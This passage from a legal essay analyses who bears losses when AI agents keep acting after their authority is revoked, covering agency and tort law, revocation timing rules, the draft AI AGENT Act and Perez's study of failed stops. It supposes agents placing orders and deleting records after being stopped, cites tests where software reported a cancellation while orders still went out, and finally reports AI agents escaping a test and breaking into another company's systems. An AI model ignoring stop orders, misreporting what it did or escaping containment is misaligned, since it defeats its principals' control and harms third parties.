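Strangers have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and damage to property. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that human agents are always liable for their own torts, and that the principal is liable too if the agent had actual authority or the principal later ratified the act. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is also liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not mean to serve the employer in any way.

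Suppose an office tells its technician at noon to stop clearing old files from a server that it shares with a neighbouring company. The technician reads the message but decides to finish the job, and at 12:10 carelessly deletes the neighbour's records. The technician disobeyed but was still trying to do the employer's work, so the office probably has to pay. If the technician is instead a freelancer whose methods the office does not control, the rule for employees does not apply, and the freelancer's actual authority ended at noon. The neighbour may then be able to sue only the freelancer, unless the office was itself careless.

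If an AI agent deletes the records, the result depends on which comparison a court accepts:

- As the office's **tool**, the AI agent commits no tort of its own. The neighbour must show that the office or the provider was careless, for example by giving the software permission to delete files it had no need to touch.
- By analogy with an **employee**, the office pays even if it took care, and the revocation is no defence, because the software was still doing the office's work.
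- By analogy with a **freelancer**, the revocation could leave the neighbour with a claim against software that owns nothing.

The freelancer analogy is the hardest to defend. The law accepts that result for people partly because a freelancer can pay, which an AI agent cannot do. The choice between the other two analogies is unsettled in American law.

The provider's liability cap does not limit the neighbour's claim against the provider, because the neighbour never agreed to it. But if the neighbour sues the office, the office is unlikely to recover the money from the provider, because standard indemnities rarely cover what an AI agent does, according to Clifford Chance. The European directive would not cover the neighbour's business records, though it might cover an employee's personal photographs on the same server.

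### The $12,000 order and the $8,000 order

The purchasing firm ended up with parts that cost $20,000. If it can resell them for three-quarters of that price, it loses $3,000 on the AI agent's order and $2,000 on the sub-agent's. In this example, the firm has paid its provider $1,200, and the contract caps the provider's total liability at that amount.

If the software is the firm's tool, the $12,000 order was the firm's own act. The supplier had no notice until 10:45, so the firm owes the price. Section 8.09 doesn't apply because there is no agent who could have disobeyed. The firm can claim its $3,000 loss only from the provider, for breach of contract or negligence, and the cap limits its recovery to $1,200.

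If the provider is the firm's agent, the firm still owes the supplier $12,000, through actual or apparent authority. Whether the provider owes the firm anything depends on when it had notice. If it had notice before ordering, either because the message entered the queue at 10:00:02 or because it should have checked the queue, it broke its duty and owes the firm $3,000. If it had notice only at 10:01:10, it owes the firm nothing, and could claim the full $12,000 from the firm under § 8.14 if it had paid the supplier with its own money. But because of the cap, the firm can again recover at most $1,200 by proving earlier notice.

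The outcome for the sub-agent's $8,000 order at 10:20 is less certain on either view. If both programs are tools, this order was probably the firm's own act too. The firm can object that it never chose the sub-agent, but it did choose software that could delegate work. In that case, the firm has lost another $2,000. The cap applies to the provider's total liability, so the firm can still recover no more than $1,200 for both orders.

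If one provider runs both programs as the firm's agent, it had notice of the revocation long before 10:20, so the order was unauthorised. The firm owes the supplier only if the supplier could reasonably trust the sub-agent, for example because the sub-agent used the AI agent's account. The firm could then claim its $2,000 from the provider, subject to the cap.

If the supplier had no reason to connect the sub-agent with anything the firm had said or done, the firm may owe nothing. The supplier could then sue the provider for lost profit under § 6.10, and the cap would not apply because the supplier never agreed to it. The provider may therefore pay more when the firm is not bound than when it is. It could avoid this by having its sub-agents tell suppliers that it gives no warranty of authority, though some suppliers would presumably refuse their orders.

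If a second provider runs the sub-agent, that provider had no notice. The sub-agent therefore still had authority, provided the AI agent was entitled to appoint it, and the firm owes the $8,000. The second provider did nothing wrong, so the firm's claim is against the first provider, whose software did not pass the message on.

| Order and legal view | Does the firm owe the supplier? | Whom can the firm claim from? | Unsettled point |
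|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000, tool | Yes | The provider, for breach of contract or negligence | Whether negligence covers a purely financial loss |
| $12,000, provider as agent | Yes | The provider, if it had notice by 10:00:40 | Whether an unread message in a queue gives notice |
| $8,000, tool | Probably | The provider, as for the $12,000 order | Whether a sub-agent the firm never chose acts for the firm |
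| $8,000, one provider as agent | Only if the supplier could reasonably trust the sub-agent | The provider | Whether notice to one program counts for both |
| $8,000, second provider runs the sub-agent | Yes, if the AI agent could appoint it | The first provider | Whether a sub-agent needs its own notice |

If a court treated the AI agent by analogy as the legal agent, the firm would in practice be left with the same claims against the provider as if the AI were treated as a tool.

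All of these claims depend on records. FBT Gibbons lists what parties will need to prove in disputes over AI purchases, including what the user told the AI agent to do and which permissions were in force when it acted. In the purchasing example, the provider probably holds the log showing when the manager's message entered the queue, and Clifford Chance warns that older technology contracts may give the customer no right to see such logs. A court can order the provider to produce the log, but few firms would sue to recover $1,200.

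## What rule should decide when revocation takes effect for AI agents?

The disputes over the $12,000 and $8,000 orders are hard partly because no rule fixes when a message to software ends its authority. A legislature could set one, or a firm and its provider could agree on one in their contract. Between a firm and its provider, a revocation should probably take effect once it has reached the provider through a suitable channel and a well-designed system has had time to act on it. Suppliers need a separate rule because they can't see the provider's queue.

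### Five possible moments

A revocation could take effect when the principal sends it, when it reaches the agent's system, at a reasonable or fixed time after it arrives, or when the model processes it. It could also take effect when a status service lists the permission as withdrawn, if outsiders have to check the service before accepting an order.

The table shows the outcome under each rule when a provider reads its messages slowly, a principal writes to the wrong address, a sub-agent can't be reached, or a stop message is forged. It assumes that the firm bears the loss on orders placed before the revocation takes effect. The loss on later orders falls on the company running the software or, under the publication rule, on the supplier that accepted the order.

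| Moment | Slow provider | Wrong address | Unreachable sub-agent | Forged message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | The provider pays for its delay | The provider pays for the firm's mistake | Its operator pays without having heard anything | Providers have reason to obey any message |
| Receipt | The provider pays, even for orders that no system could have stopped | The result depends on which addresses count | Authority continues | Providers have nearly as much reason to obey |
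| Receipt plus time to act | The provider pays once the time is up | The provider has time to forward the message | Authority continues | The provider has time to verify the sender |
| Processing | The firm pays for the provider's delay | The firm pays until the model sees the message | Authority continues | The provider can verify at leisure |
| Publication | The firm pays until the listing appears | The firm pays, because nobody lists anything | Suppliers refuse its orders | A forger must deceive the service, but can then stop every supplier |

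Processing is the worst rule for dealing with a slow provider. Suppose the provider's software checks for messages every ten minutes, although it could easily check every five seconds. The firm would pay for up to ten minutes of unwanted orders, and the provider would have no financial reason to speed up. If the provider earned a commission on each order, it would gain from the delay.

A sending rule has the opposite fault, because it lets the firm be careless. If a manager emailed the provider's sales team at 10:00 instead of pressing the stop button, the loss would shift to the provider at once. Under a receipt rule, the two companies would argue about whether the sales team's inbox is part of the system for receiving revocations. A rule that allows time to act handles the mistake better, because the provider becomes responsible only once a competent office would have forwarded the email.

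The rule could allow a fixed number of seconds for stopping an agent, so that anyone could tell from a log whether an order came too late. But a limit that suits today's software may soon be too long, and one that is too short can make a provider stop more than it should. Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the US government, on June 12, 2026, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A provider with two seconds to stop a firm's purchasing agent might similarly shut down every AI agent the firm uses.

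A contract could combine the two approaches by making the provider responsible after a reasonable time, or after thirty seconds at the latest. The firm would then need an expert witness only for orders placed within those thirty seconds.

A rule that depends on delivery cannot stop a sub-agent that has lost contact with its operator but can still reach suppliers. A sending rule would end the sub-agent's authority, but the operator would have to pay for orders it had no reason to prevent, much like the solicitors in *Yonge v Toynbee*. Publishing the withdrawal works better here because a supplier's system can find it and refuse the order without anyone reaching the sub-agent.

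Publication of the withdrawal should determine what suppliers may rely on, but the provider's duty should depend on what the firm told it. If the firm tells its provider to stop at 10:00 and the service lists the withdrawal at 10:15, the provider should not be free to keep buying for those fifteen minutes.

The rule for genuine revocation messages also affects how readily providers obey forged ones. If a provider has to pay for every order placed after a genuine message was sent, its safest policy is to obey any stop message, whether or not it is genuine. The time allowed for a provider to act should therefore include the time a good system needs to verify the sender.

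### Who can prevent a late order most cheaply?

The economic argument for these choices is that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Rasmusen (2004) argued in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* that this principle explains why the law holds principals to their agents' contracts, whether the legal ground is actual authority, apparent authority, estoppel or something else.

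In Rasmusen's model, an agent orders the wrong goods with probability f(c<sub>p</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>). Here c<sub>p</sub> is what the principal spends on precautions, such as choosing and monitoring the agent, and c<sub>t</sub> is what the third party spends, for example on confirming the order. The probability falls as either of them spends more, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If a mistake costs X, the expected cost of mistakes and precautions together is

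f(c<sub>p</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>) × X + c<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>t</sub>

An ideal rule would lead both parties to minimize the sum of their spending on precautions and the losses from mistaken orders. Ordinary contract law can't do that, because a court either upholds an order or does not. Suppliers would have no reason to check orders if courts upheld every mistaken one, and principals would have no reason to supervise their agents if courts upheld none.

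Splitting the loss would give both parties some reason to take care, but not enough. Rasmusen, drawing on work by the economist Holmström, explains that a rule can fully motivate both parties only if it punishes both after a mistake or depends on how careful each was. Putting the whole loss on the least-cost avoider is a rougher solution because it weakens the other party's incentive, but a judge or jury can apply it.

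In one of Rasmusen's examples, which is close to the gap, a principal dismisses a selling agent without telling anyone, and the agent then makes contracts with X, Y and Z. X knew of the agent's job, Y saw a letter from the principal confirming it, and Z had only the agent's word. Under the Restatement, X and Y can enforce their contracts but Z cannot. Rasmusen explains that the principal can warn known customers and demand the letter back for less than it would cost X and Y to verify every familiar agent on every deal. But no principal could afford to warn everyone a former agent might approach, so the loss falls on Z, who took no care.

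Rasmusen adds that liability discourages principals from issuing such a dangerous letter. It would likewise discourage firms from issuing credentials that last longer than necessary. A firm that gives its AI agent a 60-minute credential when a five-minute one would do makes a late order more likely, and could easily avoid doing so.

Software changes how hard it is to check an agent's authority, and so may change who the least-cost avoider is. Rasmusen discusses a 1983 case in which a lawyer named Madnick settled a client's claim without permission, forged the client's signature and kept the $7,000. A lower court thought the other side should have compared signatures or contacted the client, but the appeal court found these checks impractical. Rasmusen agreed, writing, "Even in the modern age of telephone and fax, checking up is not cheap."

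A status service makes it easy for a supplier to check whether an agent still has authority. If the firm has published the withdrawal there and the supplier knows where to look, the supplier is probably the least-cost avoider. Otherwise, the firm is still the least-cost avoider.

A supplier and a firm can normally agree on a different rule. Rasmusen points out that this freedom is less useful in agency law, because the agent whose errors are the problem would be negotiating the agreement. A supplier gains little from an AI agent's assurance that its own authority is still valid. The firm and the supplier should therefore agree on the status service themselves before the software starts buying.

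Rasmusen mostly leaves aside making the agent pay, arguing that agents are usually too poor or too hard to sue. That is true of an AI agent, but not of the company that runs it. The provider is the least-cost avoider of delays inside its own system, because it controls when a message reaches the model and one improvement serves all its customers. The firm can more cheaply make sure the message goes to the right place, and it can reduce the possible damage by setting a spending limit.

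### What faster delivery is worth

Suppose a provider serves 500 firms, and each of them stops its purchasing agent four times a year, for a total of 2,000 revocations. On average, an agent places an order every ten minutes, or 0.1 orders a minute, and a firm loses $100 when it resells the parts from an unwanted order. The provider's system takes five minutes to act on a stop message. For $60,000 a year, the provider could cut this to thirty seconds, a saving of 4.5 minutes. The yearly loss avoided would be

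2,000 × 0.1 × 4.5 × $100 = $90,000

The improvement is worth making. Suppose the provider could then get from thirty seconds to one second for another $40,000 a year.

| Improvement | Loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes to thirty seconds | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Thirty seconds to one second | About $9,700 | $40,000 | About −$30,300 |

The fastest possible system would therefore be a waste of money for these firms. This result depends on the invented figures. If an unwanted order cost only $50, even the first improvement would save $45,000, which is less than its price.

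Under a processing rule, the provider would save $60,000 by keeping the slow system, and its customers would lose $90,000. In theory, each customer could pay $120 toward the improvement to avoid an average loss of $180. But customers would first have to know how long a stop message takes, and few are likely to ask before they buy.

A receipt rule would make the provider pay for every order after the message arrived, which would come to $100,000 a year with the slow system and $10,000 with the thirty-second one. The provider would therefore buy the thirty-second system but no further improvement. It would make the same choice if the law allowed a reasonable time of thirty seconds, because it would then owe $90,000 with the slow system and nothing with the faster one.

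The two rules differ over who bears the remaining $10,000. If the firms do, they have a reason to set spending limits. If the provider does, the firms have less reason to be careful, but a court needs only a log and doesn't have to decide how fast a reasonable system would have been. A receipt rule is therefore attractive when the sums are too small to justify hiring experts. Neither rule will motivate a provider whose contract validly excludes its liability.

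### Fairness to consumers

Rasmusen thinks the least-cost avoider principle usually matches ordinary ideas of fairness. It does when a provider leaves stop messages unread for ten minutes, but it fits less well when a consumer types "stop" into a chat window without knowing that only a button on another screen stops the agent immediately. The consumer might be the least-cost avoider, because pressing the button would have taken almost no effort, yet many people would think it unfair to make them pay.

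The calculation also gives a dollar the same weight no matter who loses it. A $300 purchase may use up a consumer's grocery money, while the provider could spread the same loss over thousands of customers. Other losses, such as deleted family photographs or a private message sent to the wrong person, have no resale value to enter in the formula. Liability also encourages care only in people who know the rule, and consumers seldom know it.

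For consumers, revocation should arguably take effect when the provider receives it through any channel it appears to offer for instructions, including the chat window. The provider would pay for a few orders it could not have stopped, but could cover that cost in its prices. Businesses that can negotiate and set spending limits need this protection less, so for them it seems fair that revocation takes effect only after the provider has had a reasonable time to act.

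### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, June 2026) would let people use AI agents of their choice on large online platforms and revoke that permission, but it does not specify when a revocation takes effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have 180 days after enactment to make rules that give users an easy way to revoke permission, including a way to "promptly communicate" the request to the platform.

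The draft does not define "promptly". Suppose a user revokes permission at noon, and the platform receives the request at 12:01 but accepts a $300 order from the AI agent at 12:05. Under the draft, a platform "may" deny access to an AI agent whose user has revoked consent, so this provision allowed the platform to refuse the order but did not require it to. No other provision determines whether the user, the platform or the provider pays.

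An AI agent would also have a duty not to act inconsistently with its user's directions. The order at 12:05 seems to breach that duty, but the wording would fit a rule under which revocation takes effect when it is sent, received or processed. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its AI agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations would count against it in FTC enforcement, though a single late order might not be enough. The user could complain to the FTC, but the draft has no rule for getting the $300 back.

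The draft is stricter about delegation. An AI agent could not pass its authority to another company's software without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and that software would then owe the user the same duties. It is less clear whether this covers sub-agents run by the same provider, because the draft refers to systems "operated by another entity". The summary by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), describes the ban on unauthorised delegation without that limit.

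Within 180 days of the draft bill's enactment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would have to identify or develop standards for verifying an AI agent's identity, for permissions that users can limit and revoke, and for "real-time communication and effectuation of revocation". Requiring effectuation as well as communication matters because a message can arrive in real time and still have no effect. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) includes a kill switch for revoking consent among the technical standards that the draft needs and that developers have yet to produce.

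Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The firm suggests that NIST might draw on existing work by two standards bodies, the IETF and the IEEE. It also notes that the bill as introduced does not settle when an AI agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. A typical example is the loss from an order that an agent places with a still-valid credential after its authority has been revoked.

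A working group of federal agencies might eventually fill part of this gap. The draft would have it propose ways to prevent harm from AI agents' acts that result from fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. But its task covers harm to businesses and the government, so it seems more likely to produce a rule protecting suppliers than one protecting consumers.

The bill would also create an FTC registry of providers, which *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes as a registry for trusted AI agents. If each entry gave an address for stop requests, users would be less likely to send them to the wrong place. But the purchasing firm would probably gain little from the bill's access rules, because they cover only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and few parts suppliers are that large.

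### A right to delegate, and to stop

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) are more specific than the bill, saying that a revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop pending execution. This is one condition of their proposal that a certification scheme, rather than the platform or the user, should decide whether an AI agent may operate a user's account. Under that scheme, a platform could not refuse an AI agent that met set standards merely for being automated.

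A certifier would have to decide which pending actions the provider must stop, because the provider can't call back an order that has passed its commit point. The certifier would also have to set a deadline. Without one, a provider could arguably meet this duty by clearing its queue an hour later, even if some actions had gone through in the meantime.

Zhang and Xu would place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk, which is close to Rasmusen's principle. The provider would be responsible for failing to respect a revocation, and the platform for carelessness in its basic authentication. They acknowledge that their model does not produce a unique liability rule. It is mainly about investment, and in particular how developers spend less on adapting their AI agents to a platform that can shut them out at will.

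In one simulation of online shopping, built on assumed values, certification produced gains of $3.73 billion a year from greater investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. These figures are of almost no help in deciding when a revocation should take effect. A more useful suggestion is that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond before they are certified. A customer with a valid claim over a late order could then collect even if the provider had run out of money.

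### Perez's survey of failed stops

*The Law of Stop*, by Bar-Ilan University law professor Oren Perez, focuses more on who has the power to order a stop than on when it takes effect. In the abstract, reprinted on Legal Theory Blog, Perez argues that a way to stop a system is an institutional practice and not just a red button. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, and the law must settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. This is harder with AI agents because many actors share control of them, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

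Perez tested this theory on about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, using a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Where no usable stop existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four out of five cases and technical in the rest.

Fixing the protocol in advance keeps a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two models guards against one model's quirks. But models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, so their agreement would not prove them right. They may also have coded "no stop" when an incident report didn't mention one. Comparing their answers with those of people who had investigated some of the incidents would be a better test.

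The 80% is not the failure rate of stop commands, because a stop that works early may prevent the harm and leave no incident to record. And some harms, such as a false statement in a single answer, are over before anyone could stop them. The finding that most gaps were legal also needs caution, because a public incident report would seldom reveal a technical fault like the one in Khan's tests, where orders went out after the software had reported a cancellation.

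Perez also surveyed 39 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but a system with such a button can still take five minutes to respond to it.

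Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop through the infrastructure that AI systems run on. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop, and there would be safeguards in case it failed. Most of this is meant for dangerous systems, but a firm that wants to cancel a purchase also needs a safeguard against failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A supplier that checks credentials before accepting a purchase order could likewise stop an AI agent when the agent's provider has failed to.
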